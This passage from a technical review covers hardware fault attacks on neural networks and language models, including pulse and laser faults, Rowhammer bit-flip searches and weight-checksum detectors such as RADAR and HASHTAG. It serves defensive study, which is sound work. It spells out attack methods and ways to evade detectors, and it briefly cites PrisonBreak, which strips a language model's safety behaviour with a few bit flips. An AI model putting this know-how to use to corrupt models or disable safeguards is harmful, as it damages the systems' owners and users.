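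The next attack disturbed the instruction that stores a bias in the first fully connected layer, so that the neuron started its sum from a wrong and often very large number. A single fault of this kind reduced accuracy to between 35% and 56% with electromagnetic pulses, depending on the neuron, and to between 26% and 41% with a laser. It also pushed the network towards particular classes. For example, a fault in the first neuron's bias made the network classify about half the test images as "T-shirt". In simulation, resetting values outside a fixed range restored the original accuracy.

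The third target was ReLU in the same layer. Skipping the instruction that replaces a negative value with zero reduced accuracy only slightly, to 74%, in both the simulation and the laser experiment. Pulses reduced it to 61%. They also caused the opposite fault, turning some outputs that should have been positive into zero. This did not occur in the simulation or with the laser, so a detector could pass a test on simulated skips without being tested on this fault. Pulses also froze or restarted the board more often than the laser did.

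The damage also depends on the software. When the researchers simulated one skip in a different library for the same processor, the network classified 98 of 100 images as T-shirts. They also simplified the timing by having the microcontroller send a signal at the right moment, though they suggest that an attacker could instead recognise the program's loops from the chip's electromagnetic emissions.

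More recent work has given attackers finer control. On the same type of processor, Hommes and colleagues studied how faults change the data handled by load, store and multiply-accumulate instructions. Some changes were reproducible enough to trigger the backdoor described earlier.

Accelerators have fewer instructions to skip than microcontrollers, but many use small processors to schedule work, and some also use programmable processors for arithmetic. Skipped instructions remain a realistic fault in both kinds of processor.

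### Corrupted weight memory

Goswami and colleagues (2025) aimed electromagnetic pulses at hardware while it loaded a network's weights. Hommes and colleagues identify the device as a Zedboard, an FPGA development board. Breier and colleagues report that the weights were 8-bit integers in ferroelectric memory, which keeps its contents without power, and that the networks were versions of MobileNet, ResNet and EfficientNet that classify small colour photographs. The pulses corrupted the weights and reduced the lightweight networks' accuracy by up to 40%. Larger networks lost less accuracy, presumably because they have more redundant weights.

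The experiment involved an FPGA board, but the reported faults were in weight data, so it offers little guidance on how pulses affect an FPGA's configuration memory or multipliers. It does raise a problem for recovery, because reloading a model removes a fault only if the source copy is intact. If a pulse changed the permanent copy, every restart would load the same wrong weights.

#### Number formats under the same pulse

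In February 2026, Breier and colleagues studied whether the format in which a network stores its weights affects how well it withstands an electromagnetic pulse. They used three ResNets of different depths and VGG-11, an older design with very large fully connected layers. They tested each network with its weights stored as 32-bit and 16-bit floating-point numbers and as 8-bit and 4-bit integers.

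The researchers divided each model into chunks of up to 4 MB and wrote one chunk at a time to a separate SRAM chip. They fired a single pulse, read the memory back and put the corrupted chunk into an otherwise intact model. That model then classified 4,096 ImageNet images on an undisturbed GPU. They repeated this for 352 corrupted models.

On average, a pulse changed 5.97% of the bits for 32-bit floating point, 6.07% for 16-bit floating point, 7.51% for 8-bit integers and 6.15% for 4-bit integers. In a 4 MB memory, 6% is about two million bits, far more than a single random flip or the handful of chosen flips in a bit-flip attack. The changes also followed patterns. In the published memory listing, some rows repeated a single byte throughout, and others alternated between two values. The damage was dense in the first half of the memory and sparse in the second.

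The pattern returned at the same addresses after power cycles and on different days. Breier and colleagues attribute it to an interaction between the pulse and the circuits that read and write the memory in bursts, though they also suggest that the second half may have been too far from the probe. They did not determine whether the pulse changed the memory cells directly or made the surrounding circuits write wrong values.

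For floating-point models, the result was nearly always a complete collapse. A 32-bit floating-point number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits, and its value is

$$v = (-1)^s \times 2^{e-127} \times 1.m$$

where $s$ is the sign bit, $e$ is the exponent and $m$ is the fraction. One byte that filled whole rows was 11111110. Four copies of it make a number with an exponent of 253, or about $-1.7 \times 10^{38}$, in a model whose weights normally lie between −1 and 1. One such weight can swamp every other term in a sum. On average, 1.27% of the 32-bit weights in a chunk also became NaN, which spreads through all later arithmetic.

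An 8-bit integer weight must stay between −128 and 127, which limits the damage any single weight can do. In the signed format that Breier and colleagues describe, 11111111 means −1 and 11111110 means −2, which contradicts their explanation that a byte of all ones sets an integer weight to its maximum. If their software reads the bytes as signed, the overwritten rows turned many weights into values close to zero, which networks often tolerate well. The signed format might also explain why the integer models contained more of these two bytes after a pulse than the floating-point models did, since −1 and −2 are common weights in an undamaged integer model.

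The benefit of integers depended heavily on which part of the model the pulse corrupted.

| Network and weight format | Accuracy without faults | First chunk corrupted | Middle chunk corrupted | Last chunk corrupted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18, 8-bit integer | 68.8% | 0.07% | 0.68% | 6.37% |
| ResNet-34, 8-bit integer | 72.6% | 0.10% | 0.12% | 53.05% |
| ResNet-50, 8-bit integer | 75.2% | 0.15% | 5.20% | 49.10% |
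| ResNet-50, 4-bit integer | 74.7% | 0.12% | 0.17% | 22.19% |
| VGG-11, 32-bit floating point | 68.3% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.12% |
| VGG-11, 16-bit floating point | 68.3% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 62.84% |
| VGG-11, 8-bit integer | 68.2% | 0.15% | 68.14% | 54.13% |
| VGG-11, 4-bit integer | 68.2% | 0.07% | 65.03% | 20.21% |

The 8-bit VGG-11 lost almost no accuracy when the pulse corrupted a middle chunk. Most of its weights belong to one fully connected layer of about 98 MB, and Breier and colleagues estimate that a pulse changed only 0.6% of them. Corrupting the first chunk, which contains the early convolutional layers, reduced every model in the table to roughly chance accuracy, which is 0.1% for 1,000 classes. Integer weights therefore help against a pulse that hits an arbitrary part of the model, but not against an attacker who can time the pulse for when the first layers are in memory.

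Chunk size complicates the comparison because one 4 MB chunk is about a third of the 8-bit ResNet-18 but only 1/32 of the 8-bit VGG-11. A chunk also holds four times as many weights in an 8-bit model as in a 32-bit one, so each pulse damaged more weights in the integer models, yet they still did better.

This experiment isolates the effect of the number format. It does not measure how an accelerator responds to a pulse, because it did not use one. The memory had no error-correcting code, and no computation was running during the pulse. A weight checksum would almost certainly detect two million changed bits if it ran after the pulse and covered the corrupted copy.

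### The Neural Compute Stick 2

Intel's Neural Compute Stick 2 is a commercial USB device containing an accelerator chip called the Myriad X. Small control processors on the chip handle scheduling and communication with the host computer, while sixteen vector processors and dedicated neural network circuits do most of the arithmetic. The host sends a compiled model to the device once, then submits images and receives scores. Bhasin and colleagues (2025) had already shown that repeated pulses could make the stick misclassify images. Hommes and colleagues report that 21% of those injections succeeded.

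Kučerák, Breier and Hou carried out a much larger campaign, published in May 2026 as *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*. They tested ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and VGG-11 with one pulse per trial. In each trial they loaded the model, classified a known image to confirm it had loaded correctly, and then ran 512 ImageNet images. They fired the pulse either during this run or shortly before it, while the device was idle with the model loaded. They reloaded the model after every trial so damage could not carry over. They ran 256 trials for each combination of model and timing.

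The outcomes fell into four classes. In the first, accuracy stayed within one percentage point of normal. In the second, it changed by between one and 50 points. In the third, it fell by more than 50 points and did not recover until the host reloaded the model. In the fourth, the device stopped working properly and needed a power cycle.

| Model | Time of the pulse | No measurable change | Minor change | Lasting collapse | Device failure |
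| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | During inference | 146 | 1 | 61 | 48 |
| ResNet-50 | During inference | 122 | 7 | 79 | 48 |
| VGG-11 | During inference | 64 | 41 | 48 | 103 |
| ResNet-18 | Before inference | 175 | 0 | 47 | 34 |
| ResNet-50 | Before inference | 138 | 0 | 68 | 50 |
| VGG-11 | Before inference | 91 | 60 | 75 | 30 |

Between 18% and 31% of pulses caused a lasting collapse in accuracy, to between 1% and 5%, yet the device kept accepting images and returning scores without reporting an error. These rates don't represent the whole chip, because the researchers chose a location and settings that had often changed the accuracy and seldom crashed the device in about 16,000 exploratory trials.

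Device failures are much easier to notice. A timer on the host caught all of them by checking whether an answer arrived within a set time. The timer's coverage as a detector would depend heavily on when the pulse came. Of the 192 pulses that had a measurable effect on VGG-11 during inference, it would flag 103, or 54%. Of the 165 that had an effect when sent before inference, at the same pulse settings, it would flag 30, or 18%. The researchers have no confirmed explanation for why VGG-11 crashed so much less often when idle.

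Location and coil size also changed the ratio of silent faults to crashes. Wrong answers clustered in two separate areas of the package, while pulses between those areas mostly caused crashes. A wide coil at higher strength caused only crashes. Kučerák and colleagues suggest that the control circuits lie between the two areas, but Intel has not published the chip's layout.

#### Corruption of an idle model

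A pulse that arrives before inference has to act on something the device has stored, because there is no multiplication in progress to disturb. The results for the ResNets fit this. When the device was idle, their accuracy either collapsed or did not measurably change. Pulses during inference also caused a few minor changes. Some of these affected a single classification and disappeared when the device processed the same image again, which suggests transient faults in data moving through the chip. VGG-11 showed 60 minor changes after idle pulses, so stored corruption does not always cause a collapse. Its large fully connected layers may absorb some of the damage, although the researchers could not verify this.

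The idle results matter because many systems check a model only when they load it. A pulse can corrupt the model after that check, making every answer unreliable until the next reload. A camera that classifies ten images a second and reloads its model once a day could return hundreds of thousands of bad answers after a single pulse. An attacker also doesn't need to know when the device is working.

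Repeating the check would help, but the stick's standard software doesn't let the host read the weights back to compute a new checksum. The owner has to rely on indirect tests, such as periodically classifying a known reference image.

An idle device was sensitive in far fewer places than a busy one. In a scan of 2,750 random points with the pulse fired before inference, only three trials produced a clear collapse. An attacker who had not yet found a suitable spot would therefore need many attempts, some of which might crash the device and draw attention.

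#### What the pulse corrupted

Reloading the model restored normal accuracy after every collapse, so the pulse had not permanently damaged the chip and must have corrupted something that loading replaces. This could have been the weights, the compiled instructions that arrive with them, or configuration values such as scaling factors and DMA descriptors. The experiment cannot show which of these was corrupted, and the answer determines which detector would work. A checksum that covered only the weights would detect corrupted weights but miss corrupted instructions or configuration values.

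Kučerák and colleagues recorded the complete output after 22 collapses of ResNet-50. In 12, the scores reached the largest values the device can represent and every image received the same class. That class varied between collapses even though the pulse settings stayed the same. In the other 10, the scores stayed in their normal range. The network still predicted about 350 different classes, compared with about 640 normally, and agreed with the undamaged model on roughly 23% of images. A range check on the final scores would probably catch the first kind of collapse but miss the second.

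The timing was too imprecise to narrow down the source of the fault. Software triggered both the pulse and the inference, so their relative timing was uncertain by milliseconds, and the researchers could not tell which layer was running when the pulse arrived.

All the results come from one stick, and another might have different sensitive areas or failure rates. There were also no matched trials without pulses to show how often similar collapses occur for other reasons, such as heat or a faulty USB connection. Such causes are unlikely to be the main explanation, because collapses were concentrated in particular areas of the package, and 64 trials at another fixed setting produced ten collapses on each of two days.

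When the host queued several images at once, as a busy system would, pulses during inference crashed the device in about 48% of trials instead of 25%, and almost every remaining trial showed some change. One pulse may have affected several queued images. But the scarcity of unchanged trials may instead result from how the researchers set their threshold. These trials used only 128 images each, and the researchers found that the threshold can leave the "no measurable change" class empty in runs this short.

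The researchers propose triggering the pulse in hardware and recording intermediate results after a collapse. This could show which layer goes wrong first and whether the weights, instructions or configuration changed.

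## Bit-flip and weight-corruption attacks, and how their faults compare with glitches and pulses

Breier and colleagues fired pulses at a memory chip and changed about 6% of its bits, without choosing which ones. In a bit-flip attack, the attacker first works out which few bits of a model matter most, then flips only those. Finding the bits requires a calculation on a copy of the model and doesn't involve the victim's hardware. Making real memory flip those particular bits is often harder, and some of the best-known results don't include this step.

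### Progressive bit search

In *Bit-Flip Attack*, Rakin, He and Fan (2019) introduced progressive bit search, the standard method for choosing which bits to flip. They targeted networks with integer weights because floating-point networks hardly need a search. In their simulation, flipping the top exponent bit of one random floating-point weight broke ResNet-18. With 8-bit integer weights, 100 random flips lowered the same network's accuracy by less than one percentage point.

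A signed 8-bit weight with bits $b_7$ to $b_0$ has the value

$$w = \Delta\left(-2^7 b_7 + \sum_{i=0}^{6} 2^i b_i\right)$$

where $\Delta$ is a step size that all weights in the layer share. The search relies on the loss $L$, a number that rises as the network's outputs get worse. The gradient $\partial L/\partial w$ gives the rate at which the loss changes with a weight, and training software computes it routinely. For an individual bit, the formula above gives

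$$\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial b_i}\right| = 2^i\,\Delta\,\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}\right|$$

so the top bit of a weight always has at least twice the gradient of any other bit in it. The search then goes as follows:

1. Run a small batch of inputs through the network and compute the gradient of the loss for every weight bit.
2. In each layer, take the bit with the largest gradient, ignoring its sign. Flip it if the flip should raise the loss, which means from 0 to 1 for a positive gradient and from 1 to 0 for a negative one.
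3. Measure the loss with that single flip in place, then undo the flip.
4. Compare the layers and keep the flip that raised the loss the most.
5. Start again with the damaged network, until its accuracy is low enough.

The measurement in step 3 matters because a gradient predicts the effect of only small changes, but flipping the top bit moves a weight by half its range. If no single flip helps the attack, the search tries combinations of two or more, according to *Attacking Graph Neural Networks with Bit Flips* (2023).

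Rakin and colleagues reduced ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet from about 70% to 0.1%, the level of guessing, by flipping 13 of its 93 million weight bits. The attack took 11 flips on ResNet-50 and 17 on AlexNet. These counts are medians of five simulated runs. The attacker needs the complete weights but only a few hundred images. The images don't need correct labels because the search can use the undamaged network's outputs as its reference.

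While designing the detector in *RADAR*, Li, Rakin and colleagues (2021) ran the search 100 times on each of two networks and recorded ten flips per run. All 1,000 flips in ResNet-20 and 913 of the 1,000 in ResNet-18 hit the top bit of a weight. Most of the affected weights were small. For example, flipping the top bit of −5 (11111011 in binary) gives 123 (01111011), nearly the largest value the format allows. The chosen bits were scattered across each layer and rarely fell close together.

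Weight bit flips did more damage in the first layer than in the last, the opposite of what Ordoñez and Yang found with clock glitches. When Rakin and colleagues confined their search for bits to flip to one layer of VGG16, a classifier of small colour photographs, 20 flips in the first layer reduced accuracy to 10%, which is chance for ten classes, while 20 flips in the last layer left it at 85%. They argue that an early error grows as later layers multiply it. A convolution also applies the same weight at every position in the image, so one wrong weight produces many wrong sums, whereas a short glitch affects only the sums in progress at that moment. The persistence of a wrong weight may not be the whole explanation, though. Hommes and colleagues mention a microcontroller experiment by Etim and Szefer in which voltage glitches also caused more misclassifications in early layers than in late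 ones.

### Language models

Attacks published since late 2024 suggest that a single bit can matter even in large language models, which have billions of weights. *BitFlipScope* (2025) cites GenBFA, which cut the accuracy of an 8-bit version of Meta's LLaMA 3 8B from 67.3% to zero with three flips. GenBFA first looks for the most sensitive layer and then narrows down the weights within it. *SBFA* (2025) reports near-zero accuracy after a single flip in several language models. The critical bits were spread over many layers and types of parameter, so protecting one component would leave others exposed.

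Random flips are much less dangerous but can still do harm. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) describes 500 trials on OPT-125M, a small language model, with three random flips per 10,000 weight bits. Most trials barely affected the model's ability to predict text, but 26 (5.2%) ruined it. When the researchers replayed the flips from representative failures one at a time, they found single flips that could cause the collapse alone.

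Some attackers want to cause a particular behaviour rather than make the model collapse. Among earlier attacks, *TFL* (2026) lists PrisonBreak, which disables a language model's safety behaviour with fewer than 25 bit flips, and SilentStriker, which makes a model give wrong answers in fluent language. A check for garbled output would miss these fluent errors, which are a form of silent corruption.

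These searches generally require the model's weights, which anyone can download if the model is open. Flips found on one model can also work on related models. Developers often build vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, on top of an existing language model. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (2026) reports that choosing bits using only the language model, then flipping the same bits in the vision-language model, cut the vision-language model's accuracy by at least half in the tested configurations.

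### What Rowhammer can and cannot flip

DRAM cells slowly leak charge even without an attack, so the memory controller refreshes every row many times a second. A Rowhammer attack has to drain a cell before its next refresh. An attacker can do this from a program with no special privileges if it shares memory chips with the victim. Many modern chips refresh the neighbours of rows that programs open unusually often, but attackers have found access patterns that get around this protection.

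Rowhammer can flip bits only in weak memory cells, whose positions vary from chip to chip, and each weak cell tends to flip in only one direction. The attacker must first find these cells, then get the operating system to place the victim's data so that the target bit lands on a suitable one. The attack can also flip bits in neighbouring data that the attacker did not intend to change. Rowhammer cannot be used against memory on the accelerator chip itself, or against a device that runs only its owner's programs.

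The number of exact bits an attack needs therefore matters a great deal. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* gives a simple model. If the attacker has examined $m$ blocks of memory, each cell is weak with probability $p$, and the attack needs $r$ exact bits in different blocks, then the chance of placing all of them is

$$P = \left(1-(1-p)^{m/r}\right)^r$$

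One gibibyte contains 262,144 blocks of the usual 4 KiB size. The formula then gives these chances for one bit and for the 13 bits of the ResNet-18 attack:

| Weak cells per million | One exact bit | 13 exact bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 (very resistant memory) | 0.26% | about $10^{-48}$ |
| 33 (median of 40 DDR4 memory modules in an earlier study) | 99.98% | about 1 in 12,000 |

A list of 13 bits chosen without regard to the memory is thus nearly useless even on an average module. *DeepHammer* (2020) solves this by combining the two steps. Its search goes down the ranking of damaging bits and skips any bit unless the memory has a weak cell at the same position that flips in the right direction. The resulting list may be slightly less damaging, but the attacker can produce the flips. *BitFlipScope* cites a Rowhammer attack with this kind of search that needed 2 to 24 flips across 11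 network designs. The compact MobileNetV2 lost more than 75% of its accuracy after two flips.

Several attacks on real computers, including *DeepHammer*, flip bits in the copy of the model file that the operating system keeps in memory. Restarting the program may load the same corrupted copy, so a reload only helps if it reads the file from disk.

### An attack that accepts any flip in the right place

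*Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* introduced CoarseHammer in November 2026. This attack avoids both the search and the need for exact bits. It exploits the fact that an "8-bit" network stores some values in more than 8 bits. Integer networks usually store biases as 32-bit numbers because they are added directly to 32-bit sums. Language models also keep certain scaling values, called normalisation weights, at high precision.

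These numbers take up little memory, but errors in them can be very large. Flipping bit 20 of a bias changes the sum by $2^{20}$ = 1,048,576, which is 64 times the largest possible product of two 8-bit numbers (128 × 128 = 16,384). The network adds that bias to every output of a channel, so the whole channel goes to its upper or lower limit on every input. Gaine and colleagues saw similar damage when a pulse corrupted a bias on a microcontroller. Across six image and speech networks, the average squared change in the output scores was 65 to 12,000 times as large for a random flip in a typical bias array as for one in a typical weight array.

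The attacker needs to know only the network's structure, not its weights, gradients or any test data. Earlier work has recovered that structure by observing a program that shares the same computer. In simulation, CoarseHammer reduced the six networks to chance accuracy in at least 89.8% of runs with up to 32 flips, and four language models in at least 81.5% of runs with up to 64. By contrast, 64 flips spread evenly over all parameters left the median accuracy of five of the six smaller networks virtually unchanged. A detector test that picks bits uniformly will hardly ever hit the biases, although they are among the most damaging targets.

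Accepting any bit also makes placement far easier. On the very resistant memory in the table above, the chance of landing a useful flip was at least 94.8%, compared with 0.26% when the attack needed one exact bit. The researchers then ran the attack on a desktop computer whose memory had built-in Rowhammer protection. The median attack lowered all four language models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, to 25%, the score expected from guessing. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 96.1% to 21.6% on a ten-class task, and four smaller networks ended at or near chance. Fewer than 3% of the attacks on the smaller networks crashed the program, and none of those on the language models did.

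Continued training offered limited protection. When the owner kept training the six smaller networks while the attacker flipped up to four bits per round, every run on four of them fell to chance accuracy. ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 recovered some accuracy between flips, but only temporarily in most ResNet-18 runs. The attack depends on the high-precision values being in DRAM, so an accelerator that keeps its biases on the chip would not be vulnerable to it. A weight checksum that excludes the biases would not detect the attack.

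### GPU memory and error correction

Graphics processors, which run much of the world's neural network inference, have their own DRAM. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) produced the first Rowhammer flips on a discrete GPU, an NVIDIA A6000 with GDDR6 memory. They found only eight flips in four memory banks, but because their models used 16-bit floating-point weights, a single flip in the top exponent bit of a weight was enough to reduce the accuracy of five image classifiers by 56% to 80%.

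Lin and colleagues assumed that memory error correction was off. Error correction stores check bits alongside the data, and the usual kind corrects one flipped bit per word and detects two. Cloud customers can often turn it off, and some have a reason to, since it slows the GPU and uses up memory.

In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) produced between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four GPU models. The first attack produced 16 per gigabyte, and error correction looked like a sufficient defence while flips were that rare. The new rate is roughly 9 to 45 of every million bits, similar to the rate such attacks reach in ordinary computer memory. With error correction off, they counted the flips in each 16-byte word, which appears to be the unit that NVIDIA's undisclosed error-correcting code protects. In 16 banks they found 387 words with two flips and two words with three.

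They then turned on error correction in the A6000 and attacked four banks. The memory reported 94 uncorrectable errors, about one per hour of hammering, each of which forced a GPU reset. One word received three flips. The error-correcting code decoded these as a single error, flipped a fourth bit and logged a successful correction, so the corruption was silent and the program continued with wrong data.

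Detection also came late, so programs on the GPU kept running for about ten milliseconds after an uncorrectable error and could use the corrupted data during that time. A coverage figure would normally count such an error as detected even if the program had already output a wrong result.

Error correction is still a serious obstacle for an attacker who wants to flip one particular weight bit. It corrects a lone flip, so the chosen bit has to share its word with at least two other weak cells, and such words were very rare. Lin and colleagues instead used the uncorrected flips to corrupt the tables that control access to memory and take over the host computer. They did not attack a neural network this way, but an attacker with that level of control could overwrite the weights, and the memory would compute valid check bits for the new values.

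Lin and colleagues saw no bit flips on the newer GDDR6 cards they tried, or on cards with GDDR6X or high-bandwidth memory. Large data-centre GPUs such as the A100 and H100 use high-bandwidth memory.

The published attacks thus differ in how much of the problem they solved:

| Attack | Flips | Effect | Source of the flips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Progressive bit search, 2019 | 13 | ResNet-18 reduced to guessing | Simulation |
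| GenBFA | 3 | LLaMA 3 8B reduced to zero accuracy | Software |
| *GPUHammer*, 2025 | 1 | Accuracy of five classifiers down by 56–80% | Real GPU memory, no error correction |
| CoarseHammer, smaller networks, 2026 | 3–12 on average | Four of five at or near guessing | Real computer memory |
| CoarseHammer, language models, 2026 | 64–67 on average | All four reduced to guessing | Real computer memory |

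### Attacks that leave the stored weights intact

An attacker can also make a model fail by corrupting the program that runs it. FrameFlip (2024) uses Rowhammer to flip a bit in the linear-algebra library, the shared code that many programs use for matrix arithmetic. Hommes and colleagues note that one corrupted bit in such code can reduce a model to random guessing. The attacker needs no knowledge of the model, because every model that uses the library runs the same faulty instructions. A related 2025 attack by Chen and colleagues flips bits in the executable files that special compilers produce from a neural network.

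An attack on code must still flip an exact bit, as *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* points out, and stray flips in a shared library can disrupt unrelated programs, which might give the attack away. A weight checksum would miss the attack because the weights are unchanged. An arithmetic checksum could detect the wrong products, but only if the code that verifies it doesn't depend on the same corrupted instructions. An accelerator that does its own matrix arithmetic would not run the corrupted library code, but any instructions it loads from DRAM could be attacked in a similar way.

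Weights can also change on the way to the accelerator. In the *Deep-Dup* attack on shared FPGAs, a voltage drop makes the receiving circuit read one packet of weights twice and lose the next. If the packets A, B, C and D are due, the accelerator receives A, B, B and D. If each packet holds sixteen 8-bit weights and B and C are unrelated, about half of the 128 bits in the third position will be wrong. Every value there is still a weight from the same model, so it would pass a range check. Even a checksum attached to each packet would match, because the second B is an exact copy. To detect the error, a check would have to include the packet's position or cover the whole layer after it arrives.

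Hommes and colleagues also describe attacks on weight transfers in a microcontroller, using a laser to force bits to 1 while the processor loads weights from flash memory.

### The four kinds of fault side by side

| | Bit-flip attack by Rowhammer | Voltage glitch | Clock glitch | Electromagnetic pulse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Location | Weights, biases or program code in DRAM | Logic that shares the supply, and data in transit | Logic that shares the clock | Mostly circuits under the coil, including memory and control |
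| Number of bits | 1 to about 70 in the attacks on models above | From one bit of a sum to nearly every result | From a single comparison to thousands of parallel results | From one instruction or value to about two million memory bits |
| Pattern | Scattered, often in top bits or biases | Late, often high-order bits, and stale results | Late, often high-order bits, and stale results | Repeated bytes across memory rows, skipped instructions, wrong values |
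| Duration | Until a clean reload | Usually the affected computation | Usually the affected computation | The affected computation, or until a clean reload |
| Attacker's control | Exact bits, where weak cells allow it | Moment and strength | Moment, down to a few cycles | Approximate area, moment and strength |
| Access | A program on the same machine, and usually knowledge of the model | The device itself, a circuit on the same FPGA, or software voltage settings | The device and often its internal clock | Close physical proximity, with the package intact |

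The row on control does not separate choosing which bits change from reproducing the same fault. Hommes and colleagues' survey of physical attacks rates an attack's precision as high when its effect on the data is reproducible. Four of the five clock-glitch entries are rated low, while the pulses of Breier and colleagues are rated high because they produced the same pattern day after day, even though nobody could choose the bits. Reproducibility alone can help an attacker evade a detector. Someone with an identical device could try different settings until one fault escapes detection, then repeat it on the victim's device.

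#### Thirteen bits against two million

The pulse changed 6% of the bits in a 4 MB memory, or about 2.01 million of 33,554,432. Progressive bit search needed 13 flips to ruin ResNet-18, so the pulse changed roughly 155,000 times as many bits. It did not always do more damage, since the 8-bit VGG-11 lost almost no accuracy after a pulse on a middle chunk.

The larger fault is usually easier to detect. If 13 bits were flipped in 13 different weights, a detector that saves time by checking a random 1% of the weights before each run would have a chance of $1 - 0.99^{13}$, or about 12%, of examining at least one of them. With two million changed bits, it would be practically certain to find some.

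Error correction responds differently. The 13 scattered flips would almost certainly fall in 13 separate words, and the memory would correct them all. After the pulse, a 16-byte word would contain 7.7 wrong bits on average, far more than the code can correct. The memory would raise many alarms, but it would decode some words with an odd number of errors as having a single flip, change one more bit and pass the result on as correct.

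## Detectors that check the stored weights

Error-correcting memory uses the same number of check bits for every part of a model. A detector designed for neural networks can use far fewer if its designers know which bits an attacker will probably flip. Several weight checkers keep their overhead low this way, because progressive bit search nearly always picks the top bit of a weight. Their published detection rates therefore mostly describe that kind of attack, and their response to other corruption has to be calculated from each checker's arithmetic.

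### RADAR: two bits for each group of weights

Li and colleagues designed *RADAR* for models with 8-bit weights. Before deployment, the owner computes a two-bit signature for every group of weights and stores the signatures in memory on the chip, which Rowhammer cannot reach. Each time the processor fetches weights from DRAM, it computes the signatures again and compares them with the stored ones. The calculation goes as follows:

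1. Divide a layer into groups of $G$ weights, taking the members of each group from places far apart in the layer (interleaving).
2. Give each weight a plus or minus sign according to a secret 16-bit key (masking).
3. Add up the signed weights to get a sum $M$.
4. Keep two bits of the sum:

$$S_A = \lfloor M/256 \rfloor \bmod 2, \qquad S_B = \lfloor M/128 \rfloor \bmod 2$$

If a signature does not match, the processor sets every weight in that group to zero.

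Flipping the top bit of an 8-bit weight changes it by 128, so one such flip always changes $S_B$. Two such flips in one group change the sum by either 256, which changes $S_A$, or zero, which leaves both unchanged. The example below uses a group of four weights, −5, 12, 30 and −9, with mask signs +, −, + and −, and writes each signature as $S_A$ followed by $S_B$.

| Top bits flipped | Plain sum | Signature | Masked sum | Signature |
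| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 28 | 00 | 22 | 00 |
| −5 becomes 123 | 156 | 01 | 150 | 01 |
| −5 becomes 123, 12 becomes −116 | 28 | 00 (missed) | 278 | 10 |
| −5 becomes 123, −9 becomes 119 | 284 | 10 | 22 | 00 (missed) |

An attacker who knows that the detector uses a plain sum can keep the sum at 28 by pairing a flip that raises one weight with a flip that lowers another. The mask catches this pair because 12 now counts negatively, but it also misses some pairs that a plain sum would catch. With a random mask, any two top-bit flips in the same group cancel half the time, so the attacker cannot choose a pair that is certain to cancel. The mask helps only against an attacker who knows about the detector. Of the 913 top-bit flips that progressive bit search chose in ResNet-18, 897 went from 1 to 0, and a plain sum catches any two flips in the same direction.

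Interleaving makes it less likely that two flips share a group. Without it, the detector caught nearly all of ten flips on ResNet-20 when groups were very small, but only about seven when groups held 64 weights. Li and colleagues also tested an attacker who adds ten flips to cancel the first ten. Detection of this attack dropped sharply without interleaving but stayed near its usual level with it. The grouping should also be secret, because a 16-bit key presumably repeats many times within a group of 512 weights, so an attacker who knew the grouping could pick two weights with the same sign.

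#### Detection, repair and cost

Li and colleagues simulated 100 attacks of ten bit flips each on ResNet-18, and *RADAR* caught 9.6 of the ten flips on average. The flips reduced accuracy from 69.79% to 0.18%. Zeroing the flagged groups restored it to 66.33% with groups of 128 weights and to 60.69% with groups of 512. Zeroing works because most weights are already close to zero, so losing a few groups does less harm than keeping one very large weight.

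With groups of 512, the signatures take up 5.6 KB. The check added 0.58% to the running time, or 1.83% with interleaving. On the much smaller ResNet-20, with groups of eight, the signatures take up 8.2 KB and the check added 5.27%. Li and colleagues measured these times on a simulated general-purpose processor, so they are only a rough guide to the added time on an accelerator.

Flips in lower bits are harder to catch. Flipping bit $k$ changes the sum by $2^k$, and the signature changes only if the sum crosses a multiple of 128. If the sums are spread evenly, this happens half the time for the second-highest bit, a quarter of the time for the one below it, and less than 1% of the time for the lowest bit. *RADAR* would therefore flag about 25% of single flips at random bit positions, compared with 100% of single flips in top bits. Li and colleagues argue that the lower bits matter less, because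 an attacker restricted to the second-highest bit needed about 30 flips instead of ten to do the same damage to ResNet-20. A third signature bit would also catch single flips in the second-highest bit.

### HASHTAG: whole layers, but only some of them

In *HASHTAG* (2021), Javaheripi and Koushanfar use a stronger check on fewer weights. They estimate how much the loss would change if each weight $p$ changed sign, using

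$$S(p) \propto \left(p\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial p}\right)^2$$

and score each layer by the average of its five most sensitive weights. The detector then computes an 8-bit hash of each of the highest-scoring layers while the network runs. It uses the Pearson hash, which processes a layer one byte at a time:

$$h_i = T[\,h_{i-1} \oplus x_i\,]$$

Here $x_i$ is the next weight, $\oplus$ is a bit-by-bit comparison that gives 1 wherever two bits differ, and $T$ is a shuffled list of the numbers from 0 to 255. No number appears twice in $T$, so different inputs always give different outputs. If exactly one weight in the layer has changed, the difference carries through every later step and the final hash must be wrong, whichever bits of that weight flipped.

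If two or more weights have changed, a later change can undo the effect of an earlier one. Only one of the 256 possible values would do this, so the chance of a miss is about 1/256 per layer. Javaheripi and Koushanfar confirmed this rate with random changes to an input of 1,000 bytes. For $l$ hashed layers that each contain several changed weights, the formula is

$$P_{\text{miss}} = \left(\frac{1}{256}\right)^{l}$$

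This is the probability of a miss, although they call it a lower bound on detection. It assumes that the attacker cannot calculate a cancelling change, which is why the owner keeps the order of the weights in the hash secret. It also assumes that the corruption reaches a hashed layer, since otherwise the probability of a miss is 1.

Javaheripi and Koushanfar ran progressive bit search 50 times on each of six networks. Their detector flagged every attacked model after hashing one layer of VGG11 or AlexNet, two of ResNet-20 or ResNet-18, three of ResNet-34 and five of MobileNetV2. With 50 attacks per network, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 6%. Their threat model also allows for an attacker who knows which layers the detector hashes, but they tested the standard search, which does not try to avoid those layers. An attacker who avoided them would probably need more bit flips,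 as Rakin and colleagues did when they confined their search to the last layer of VGG16.

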